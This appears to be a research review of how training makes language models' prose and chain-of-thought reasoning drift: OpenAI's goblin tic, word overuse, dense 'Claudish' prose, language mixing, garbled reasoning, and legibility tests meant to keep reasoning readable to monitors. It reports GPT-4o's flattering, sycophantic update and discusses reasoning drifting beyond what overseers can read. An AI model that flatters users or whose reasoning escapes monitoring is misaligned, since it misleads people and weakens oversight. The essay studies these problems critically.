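Mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt even when the rates are very different. For example, they might rise from 1 to 10 per 1,000 replies with the prompt and from 1 to 10 per 100,000 without it. Both are tenfold increases, but someone reading a few hundred ordinary replies would miss the second. The rise without the prompt is fairly direct evidence that a habit can spread through shared weights from prompts where training rewards it to prompts where nothing rewards it.

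OpenAI also describes how a tic can build up when developers reuse a model's outputs as finetuning examples, which could carry the habit from one model to the next. When OpenAI searched the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. The loop could explain this, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have been part of its own training. Finding goblins in the finetuning data shows that the loop was possible, but not how much it contributed. Training two copies of a model, one on the original examples and one on a filtered set, would measure this, but OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison.

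The search also turned up verbal tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. So once one odd word is confirmed, related words are worth searching for, but someone has to read examples in context before adding a word to the list.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop supports the link with the personality but is little evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality removed a prompt without changing the weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. Employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress them.

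### Flattery in GPT-4o

A word is easy to count once somebody suspects it, but an earlier OpenAI case involved a habit with no fixed wording. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said that its tests before launch had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company launched the update because of these results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

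The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing whether users liked the new model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like flattery and the training had just optimised for their approval.

One way to measure sycophancy is to ask a model each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer that the user says they believe, and count how often the model switches to the user's answer. A developer can run this test on every release. The testers' unease about GPT-4o could have prompted such a test, just as complaints about overfamiliarity led OpenAI to discover that its models were mentioning goblins more often.

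### Overused words and human feedback

The best-known examples of words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", come from scientific abstracts. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether training on human preferences causes this overuse. They compared the pretrained Base version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. They had both models continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, which produced more than 2 million words from each model.

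The table shows some of the words whose use rose most, in occurrences per million.

| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% |

The largest percentage increases are unstable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the whole collection. If the Base model had written "nuanced" a couple more times, the increase would have been less than half as large. The change is real, since the Instruct model used the word around a hundred times. But a ranking by percentage puts rare words at the top, so a developer who wants to know what readers will notice should also look at the difference in rates, which is larger for "underscore" and "firstly" than for "nuanced".

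"Radar" is a different kind of error. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct model stayed on topic more than the Base model did. Counting how many replies contain a word, rather than its total occurrences, would help identify words that come from a few prompts.

The list as a whole seems to capture the words people complain about. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. Of 32 words that earlier research had described as overused by language models, 28 were on the list.

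However, instruct models differ from base models in several ways. Meta trained on human preferences with DPO, not reinforcement learning, and also used supervised finetuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other changes is known to cause overuse of words, but the comparison can't rule them out.

They therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. For each of 50 medical abstracts, they had the Instruct model write 500 versions from the same keywords. They discarded any version that contained one of the 21 most notorious "AI words", since readers might recognise those and react against them. They scored each remaining version by how many words on their list it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. They then selected 30 pairs in which both abstracts had the same content and nearly the same length but very different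 scores.

The researchers recruited the 400 participants from the Global South, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs from a set of only 30. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but they tested that figure against zero instead of 50%. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

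The experiment is therefore weak evidence that raters like these words. Even a slight preference would matter, because the optimum under a weak KL penalty can turn it into a large change. The preference also wasn't uniform. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does, though they noticed this pattern only after collecting the data.

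It is also unclear why raters would like such words. The words might be more common in the raters' own varieties of English, younger people might prefer them, or people skimming an unfamiliar text might treat them as a sign of quality. The experiment had no comparison group from other countries, so it can't separate these explanations. A developer who has the original preference data can at least check whether raters preferred these words, by counting how often each one appears in the replies they chose and in those they rejected.

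### Claudish

Complaints about newer models often concern whole sentences. In University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes "Claudish" as a compressed style that Claude Code and other coding agents tend to use. It uses compact technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" and packs fairly complicated relationships into very short statements. Deng built a translator that turns it into ordinary English.

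Deng has also started using some of the expressions himself, such as "byte-identical". This complicates comparisons between models and people, because recent human writing may already contain the models' habits. The medical abstracts in Juzek and Ward's study avoid this problem because they date from 2020, before such models were in wide use.

Counting words misses some of the habits that readers dislike. A blog post on slhck.info (2026) complains about documents revised by Claude in which the new text refutes a mistake the reader never heard about. Every word in such a passage may be ordinary, so detecting it would require a judge, human or model, that sees only the final document and marks each reference to something the document hasn't introduced.

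### Features that make prose hard to read

Some features of grammar fall between these two extremes. A program can find them, and psychologists have linked them to slow or difficult reading. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted several of them in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* The examples come from the models' replies.

| Feature | Example | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
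| Relative clause with its own subject and no "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and verb don't fit together literally |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
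| Long gap between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" arrives |

They also counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection, and measured perplexity with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. Longer sentences have room for longer gaps between related words, so a model could have scored badly on the gap measure just for writing longer sentences. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the measure as if every model and human source had the same mix of sentence lengths.

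The study covered nine frontier or near-frontier models from the Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi families and five small open models. Twelve models held casual conversations on ten topics with another model that played a human user. The nine stronger models also fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing the work with a simulated owner. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, for which the researchers had 2,934 highly rated essays by American students.

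#### The translation control

A difference between two texts might come from their content rather than their style. A model that explains a software bug will use more technical nouns than a person discussing a film. To hold the content fixed, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence from English into Japanese and back with a translation model, then counted the features again. If a feature became less common, there must have been another way to say much the same thing that the original model didn't use.

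For nearly all the stronger models, in all three settings, the original text had more unusual word pairs and higher perplexity than its translated copy. For most of these models, the original also had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, and more relative clauses without "that". It had fewer relative clauses with "that", so the models seem to have been leaving out optional words. In conversation and coding, the originals also had more stacked nouns and longer gaps between related words. In the essays, the gaps were about the same or slightly longer after translation, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

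This control has a weakness, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote the original. A novelist's sentences would probably also lose some of their rare word pairs. The translator doesn't make every text more ordinary, since text from the small models (the Llama models and the pretrained version of Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters) hardly changed on the word-pair and perplexity measures. But this is only weak evidence against the objection, because a translator has little to simplify in text that is already plain. Translating the students' essays in the same way would show how much of the effect is specific to models.

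Among the Olmo models, the effects were smallest in the pretrained version, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the version trained to reason, which resembled the frontier models. We would expect this pattern if training for reasoning made the prose denser. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a technical problem gave the reasoning model a different system prompt from the others in conversations and essays.

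#### Comparison with people

All nine stronger models used more unusual word pairs than people did, and more lifeless subjects with verbs for living things, as in "the argument bites". Both results come from essays, because Clark and colleagues had no human figures for these features in conversation or coding. Students aged roughly 11 to 18 wrote the human essays, and a professional columnist might also use both features more than a school student does. The researchers left the students' spelling mistakes in place, and a misspelt word usually creates a pair that doesn't occur in the reference collection. This should have raised the students' count of unusual pairs, but the models' counts were still higher.

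In conversation, most of the nine models also had longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than people did. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, because the human text was film and television subtitles, which don't usually include explanations of topics such as mortgages.

Comparing one release with the next avoids most of these problems, because both models answer the same prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons across features and settings. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, a stricter standard than statistical significance. The 21 comparisons are not independent, since several features came from the same ten conversations and five coding sessions per model. Even so, such a consistent change would be surprising by chance.

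A separate count by Graphite, a marketing agency, found a change in the same direction. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the agency gave ten models the same article-writing prompt and compared the results with human articles on 9,974 matching topics. A measure of how much overall word choice differed from human writing fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. By contrast, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) finds that the vocabulary of the GPT models has moved further from human writing.

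Em-dashes dropped by 99% but the overall measure dropped by only 19%, which shows that a developer can nearly eliminate one notorious habit while most of the others remain. In its articles, Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as human writers did. An audit based on a fixed list of known tics will make each release look better than it is, so it's worth searching for new ones every time.

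Clark and colleagues did not test human readers. They rely on earlier research that links each feature to reading difficulty, often in experiments with isolated sentences. A feature that slows reading in a laboratory may not matter much in a friendly chat, where a phrase like "the job you hate" is not difficult. A direct test would be to give some people the original replies and others a plainer version with the same content, then measure how long they take to read and how many comprehension questions they answer correctly.

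### Does pressure for short answers cause it?

Clark and colleagues suggest that the dense style comes from RLVR. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the text, and length limits favor brevity, so a model might learn to say as much as possible in as few tokens as possible. The same pressure could affect chains of thought, where there is even less reason to write for a human reader. RLHF is a less likely cause of the dense style because it tends to make replies longer.

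They tested part of this idea on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each event allowed at least two correct sentences, and in three of the four types used in training, one was a token shorter than the other. The model could write "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote", for example. The reward was

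R = c × f − λ × (number of tokens)

where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it has the right format and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty per token. The researchers trained the model with GRPO at four values of λ, with and without a KL penalty, and repeated each combination with three random seeds.

At the optimum with a KL penalty of strength β, each token saved multiplies the odds of the shorter sentence by exp(λ/β). The experiment used β = 0.04. If the starting model chose the shorter sentence half the time, the optimum would be as follows:

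| λ | Factor on the odds | Share of shorter sentences at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 92% |

These figures are only a guide. The runs lasted 500 steps and may not have reached the optimum. The training code also put the KL penalty in the loss as k3, which penalises start-first KL and so would tend to preserve the longer sentences.

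The results were as expected. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for shorter sentences grew gradually as λ increased. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained sentence types where it was optional. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, and a model that almost never includes it has lost this distinction.

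In the runs with neither penalty, the model used the shorter form from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Both forms earned the same reward, so training probably reinforced whichever form the model happened to use more early on. A developer who ran only one seed could easily have mistaken the result for an effect of the reward.

Clark and colleagues also tested sentence types that the model had not seen in training. The preference carried over to similar types, such as leaving out "that" in "was sure that the door was locked". Of four less similar types, only one changed, and only without a KL penalty. The model became more likely to choose "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house". It didn't become more likely to choose active sentences over longer passive ones, or "to catch the train" over "in order to catch the train". In the fourth type, the starting model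 already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" so strongly that there was little room for an increase.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for it, and that a KL penalty slows the change. It doesn't show that the same pressure produces Claudish, because leaving out "that" is a small part of the style and this training gave the model no occasion to stack nouns or invent verbs. The weak transfer to other constructions is also some evidence against the idea that models learn a general tendency to compress, although a small model trained for 500 steps on one narrow task may not behave like a frontier model.

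### An explanation from Anthropic

IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a related explanation of why Claude's writing got worse, from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on finetuning Claude. Kernion said on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic had focused more on maths and code in the models after Opus 4.6, and had trained them extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models. He thought Claude had learned to write for AI readers as a result. A language model can hold far more of a text in working memory than a person can, so an explanation that suits it may be much too dense for people.

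Kernion traced the problem to the rewards, some of which favour text that models understand, while others favour text that people find easy to read. The more a developer trains on maths and code, the more it has to reward readable explanations to compensate. He said that Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5, and that he hadn't been as happy with a model's writing since Opus 4.6. He didn't claim that Opus 5.5 was the better writer of the two.

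Kernion's account is worth taking seriously because he knows things about Claude's training that outside researchers don't. But it isn't experimental evidence, because several parts of the training changed at around the same time and the report gives no result from changing only one of them. The improvement that Clark and colleagues measured in Opus 5.5 is consistent with his account, but it would be equally consistent with any other successful fix.

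Clark and colleagues blame pressure to save tokens, which should make prose denser regardless of who reads it. Kernion blames training for readers with an unusually good memory, which could make prose denser even without that pressure. To test these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model to write technical explanations and reward each one by how well a reader answers questions about it. Some copies would write for a strong language model and others for people, or for a weaker model that stands in for them. Half of each group would also have a length penalty. Counting the same grammatical features in all four groups would show how much each pressure contributes.

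## Testing whether reasoning text can still be read

Users complain when they find goblins or overly dense prose in a model's final answers. Few users read the model's chain of thought, and some developers publish only a summary of it, so drift there can easily go unreported. People who oversee AI systems want the full text to be readable because a monitor can then check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*).

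### Why the reward leaves the reasoning free

Suppose a model writes a chain of thought z and then an answer, and earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its average reward on a prompt x is

Σ π(z|x) × P(right answer | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought. The wording of z affects the reward only by changing the chance of a right answer. If the model could reason equally well in a private code, it would earn the same reward. In supervised finetuning, by contrast, the loss depends on the probability of every token in the example reasoning.

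Even with this freedom, the reasoning need not change much. With a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy π* is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Suppose 10% of the starting model's chains of thought mix two languages, and these lead to a right answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. At the optimum, the share that mixes languages rises only to 11.8%.

Real training can go much further than this, because whichever style is more common early on can reinforce itself, and a habit learned on one problem can carry over to others.

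### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without supervised finetuning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

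DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but set its coefficient β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore did little to keep the model close to its original way of writing.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

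A 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 words in the wrong language gets a language-consistency reward of 0.95. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward, writing a tenth of the words in another language increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

GRPO makes the effect less even than this suggests, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 replies to a problem are right, but one has 2% of its words in the wrong language and the others have none. That reply gets an adjusted score of −3.87, the same score it would get if it were the only wrong answer among 16 otherwise identical replies. The language reward is therefore strong on problems the model always solves and weaker on problems it sometimes solves.

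DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same either way, while coding performance was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer reasoning they can read. The test model had already learned to reason by imitation, so the reward could affect performance differently in a large model that learns through reinforcement learning alone.

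The formula checks which language each word belongs to, but not whether the words make sense. If the target language is English, a chain of thought consisting of "table table table" would receive the full language reward.

### Is mixing languages a fault?

Bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, often because a word in the other language is more precise or comes to mind faster. Sullivan and Koller mention this in a footnote and leave open whether language mixing is drift.

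*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) reports similar patterns in models. In one example, a model reasoning in Chinese used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The two obvious Chinese translations are more ambiguous, and each takes two tokens instead of one. The model also switched completely to English when it got stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

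The table shows how often several models switched between Chinese and English on 500 maths problems posed in Chinese. With English prompts, the same models almost never switched.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
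| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR and language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers language mixing. The models they compare differ in more than RLVR, so their better evidence is that mixing increased across checkpoints of a single training run. Replies that mixed languages also scored higher than other replies to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them.

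They point out that R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account, and suggest that their method of always picking the most likely token may be responsible. The choice of measure also matters, because R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, and DeepSeek's reward is based on a share rather than a count of problems.

In a test of whether mixing languages helps, blocking English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese maths problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in problems from China's college entrance exam, however, blocking English improved accuracy.

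The 5.6-point drop probably overstates the benefit of mixing. The model had learned to reason with English available, so blocking English forced it to write text it had rarely produced in training. DeepSeek discouraged mixing during training, which gave its model time to adapt, and saw no clear loss in maths. Mixing seems useful to a model that has come to rely on it, but a model trained without it may do nearly as well. Mixing also need not be a problem for a monitor that reads both languages.

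### Garbled reasoning

Some reasoning is hard to read in any language. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes another OpenAI model, o3, as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since repeating a word would not save tokens. They think o3's writing drifted because nothing kept it humanlike.

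The Chinese news article *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) recounts an interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads frontier models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen noticed that a few words, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade", became much more common during training. He estimates that the models use these words in something close to their English meaning about a third of the time, and that the meaning is otherwise too vague to determine.

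One of these words, "craft", does seem to have a consistent use. In phrases like "let's craft message to final", it appears to mark the move from private reasoning to the reply that the user sees. Counting words would show that "craft" became more common, but working out its meaning requires comparing many passages. Someone who sees only one might think the model was just being wordy.

### A serving fault in the evidence

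Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* provided the most systematic evidence of garbled reasoning, but part of it has not held up. Jose had DeepSeek-R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer options, and used GPT-4o to score the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4% of the chains of thought scored 7 or more, a range that included complete gibberish.

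R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model for customers. Jose had used one of these companies, Targon. The LessWrong post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same code but a different provider, Novita.

| Provider | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
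| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly right. The 20.3% comes from a recount of Jose's published data, which did not match the figure in the paper.)

The weights were supposed to be the same, so the difference most likely comes from how Targon ran the model, though nobody has identified the fault. Both providers appear to have used the same 8-bit format, so rounding the weights to save memory probably isn't the cause.

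Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the original paper did not support some of its conclusions. He also said that GPT-4o had scored some legible but hard-to-follow reasoning too high. He regretted not first testing each provider's copy of the model for general ability. This check takes little effort and is useful in any legibility study, because a copy that gives worse answers than it should may also write worse reasoning.

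It is unclear whether garbled text can be useful to a model. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that removing the illegible parts lowered accuracy considerably, which suggests that the model was using them. But removing text also makes the model continue from a context it would never have produced, which could itself lower accuracy. A fairer test would also remove readable passages of the same length from similar positions and compare the two drops in accuracy.

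The rerun provides evidence that the garbled text was less useful than the readable reasoning the model could have written. On questions where Targon's reasoning was most garbled, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions. As Jose points out, the garbled text could still have been better than no reasoning.

These results cover one model with a serving problem. They don't explain the odd vocabulary in OpenAI's models, which evaluators saw in text they received from OpenAI or through its partnerships.

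### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller try to show when RLVR leads to drift, using both proofs and experiments. They define a model's drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

where P is the distribution of reasoning z and answers y in human language. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require it to be fixed and to give every possible text some probability. Because human language comes first, the measure grows mainly when a model stops producing things that people write.

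They prove three results for a reward that checks only the final answer:

- **RLVR sets no upper limit on drift.** Whatever the starting model and task, some sequence of models has a reward that never falls and a drift as large as you like.
- **SFT does set a limit.** If each model in a sequence fits the example data at least as well as the previous one, drift stays below some finite number.
- **Limiting drift limits reward.** For any cap on drift, a higher cap allows a higher maximum reward.

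The proof of the first result constructs a policy that writes the least humanlike reasoning possible and then always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing this policy with the starting model never lowers the reward. As the policy's share of the mixture approaches 100%, the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero, and the drift grows without limit.

The proof shows that the reward permits drift, not that training will cause it. Its definition of an RLVR run includes any sequence of models whose reward doesn't fall, even one that jumps to gibberish in a single step. A real policy learns from text it has just written and would probably never try the strange reasoning in the proof. Sullivan and Koller make the same point, and add that RL's Razor, the finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started, is evidence against drift.

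The second result is also weaker than it sounds, because the limit in the proof can be enormous. The limit is roughly at least as large as the highest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the example data. If each token of a 200-token text is twice as likely in human language as in the data, the ratio is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and a limit of 10⁶⁰ nats is too large to rule out any drift that could happen in practice. An SFT run can also drift more than an RLVR run, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, for example if the examples are badly written.

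### Must better models be less readable?

Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion from the third result: developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving models with RLVR. However, the proof relies on the model's answer, not its reasoning. The policy with the highest reward always gives the same answer to a question, while people at least occasionally give others. The KL divergence is then infinite because the model gives zero probability to something that people sometimes write.

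Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever their reasoning, and give the same wrong answer the other 10%. Suppose a model writes its reasoning exactly as people do but answers correctly more than 90% of the time.

| Model's chance of a right answer | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The reasoning is equally readable in every row of the table. The table also shows that a cap on drift may reduce accuracy very little, since a cap of 0.14 nats still allows 99% accuracy. As Sullivan and Koller also point out, the theorem doesn't specify how much reward a developer would give up at a realistic level of drift.

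They anticipate the objection about answers and reply with the example of a problem that people rarely solve. Most human reasoning about such a problem is wrong and leads to a wrong answer. If a model kept writing the same reasoning but gave the right answer, the words would no longer mean what they used to, which would be bad for a monitor.

The reply omits a third possibility, that the model writes correct reasoning that people can follow but rarely think of. Suppose 1% of people find a clear proof and the other 99% make the same failed attempt. A model that writes the clear proof 99% of the time has a drift of 4.50 nats. Now suppose 99% of people reason clearly, 1% write gibberish, and a model writes the gibberish 99% of the time. Its drift is also 4.50 nats, so Sullivan and Koller's measure can't distinguish a model that explains things unusually well from one that no one can understand.

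The third theorem therefore doesn't establish that a cap on illegibility must reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller didn't test it experimentally, although they plan to. They cite the drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward as supporting evidence, but that drop was slight in coding and absent in maths.

### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

For their experiments, Sullivan and Koller replaced the uncomputable measure with a test of how easily other models can follow the reasoning. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions written by people. Some copies learned by SFT and others by a variant of GRPO, with five random seeds for each combination, or 30 runs in all. The test works as follows:

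1. The trained model writes its reasoning and an answer to a problem it hasn't seen in training.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three small instruction-following models read each partial text, without the problem, and guess the final answer.
4. A guess counts as correct if it matches the trained model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

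If the readers could see the problem, they might solve it themselves and ignore the reasoning. Scoring by agreement lets clear reasoning towards a wrong answer count as legible.

The trained models differed in accuracy, which could affect legibility. SFT worked better than RLVR for Llama and Gemma, and worse for Qwen. So the researchers ran the comparison twice, once with the best checkpoint from each run and once with checkpoints that performed similarly. For Llama and Gemma, they matched each RLVR run with the checkpoint closest in accuracy from the corresponding SFT run. For Qwen, they chose an earlier RLVR checkpoint to match SFT.

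In the table, a negative difference means that the readers followed the RLVR model's reasoning less well than the SFT model's.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched checkpoints | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Matching the accuracies barely changed the results, so lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

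The size of the effect is less clear because the paper doesn't give units for these figures. Each is the area under a curve of the difference at the ten cut-off points. Some of the paper's other areas would be implausibly large if the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9, so each tenth of the text probably counts as one unit. In that case, −0.24 means an average gap of about 3 percentage points in correct guesses, or about 7 points across the last four cut-offs if the whole gap comes from them.

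In one printed example of the reasoning that readers had to follow, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more, and the question is how many they have together. The Gemma model trained with RLVR correctly calculates that Amy has 70 friends, but then gives the number of Lily's friends as 50 + 50 = 100 and adds 20 to get 120. The final answer is correct, even though Lily has 50 friends, not 100.

The model relies on such text. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with text of similar length from another problem, the model gave its original answer a much lower probability.

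However, the guessing test measures how early a text states its result as well as how readable it is. A repetitive argument that states the result halfway through will score higher than a clear one that reaches it only in the last line. The SFT models had also learned to imitate GSM8K's own solutions, and the readers may well have seen similar solutions in their training, so some of the SFT models' advantage could come from a familiar format. Asking people to follow the same partial texts would help to separate these explanations.

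### Does a new kind of task cause drift?

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when the starting model can't yet do the task, because the model then has to discover new behaviour, and new ways of writing may come with it. If the model already succeeds some of the time, training only has to make its successful behaviour more common.

Qwen fits the first description. Before training, it often solved the problem but then invented and answered further questions, and the scoring code counted only the last answer. It scored 20% by that rule, but in another 41% of its replies the first answer was right. Much of its later improvement therefore came from learning to stop after answering the original problem. Llama's first or last answer was right only 8% of the time, and Gemma's only 3%, so they had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow.

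This agrees with the hypothesis, but the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining. The task was hardest for Gemma, yet Gemma drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that GRPO gives a model little to learn from when it almost never succeeds. This is plausible, but combined with the hypothesis it can account for either more or less drift on a harder task. A stronger test would be to train one model on several tasks of different difficulty and check whether drift peaks at intermediate difficulty.

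The researchers note that their models' reasoning never became as garbled as that of some frontier models. With such small models and only one dataset, the experiment can't show whether the same mechanism produces "Ear illusions".

### Do separate runs drift apart?

If RLVR always changed language in the same way, developers could learn the new dialect once, or use one trained model to monitor another. To test whether it does, Sullivan and Koller replaced the three readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method.

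| Difference between RLVR and SFT | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Matched checkpoints | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

For Llama and Gemma, models from different RLVR runs were worse at interpreting each other's reasoning than models from different SFT runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in a different direction, so even a model trained on the same data might be an unreliable monitor. For Qwen, where they found almost no drift, the RLVR models were better at interpreting each other's reasoning.

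The SFT runs all imitated the same solutions, so we would expect each to be able to use the others' reasoning. The RLVR models may also have been worse at reading in general, because this test changes both the text and the model that reads it. To check this, one could compare how well each run guesses from its own reasoning with how well it guesses from the other four runs' reasoning. If each run had developed a private way of writing, it should do clearly better with its own.

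The conclusion is plausible even so, because chance can decide which of several equally rewarded ways of writing a run adopts.

### How useful is the reasoning to a weaker model?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) applied a similar test to much stronger models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models working on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school entrance exams. Two weaker models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, then continued the reasoning from increasingly long parts of each successful chain. The paper's measure, "transfer utility", is the weaker models' average accuracy over all the lengths.

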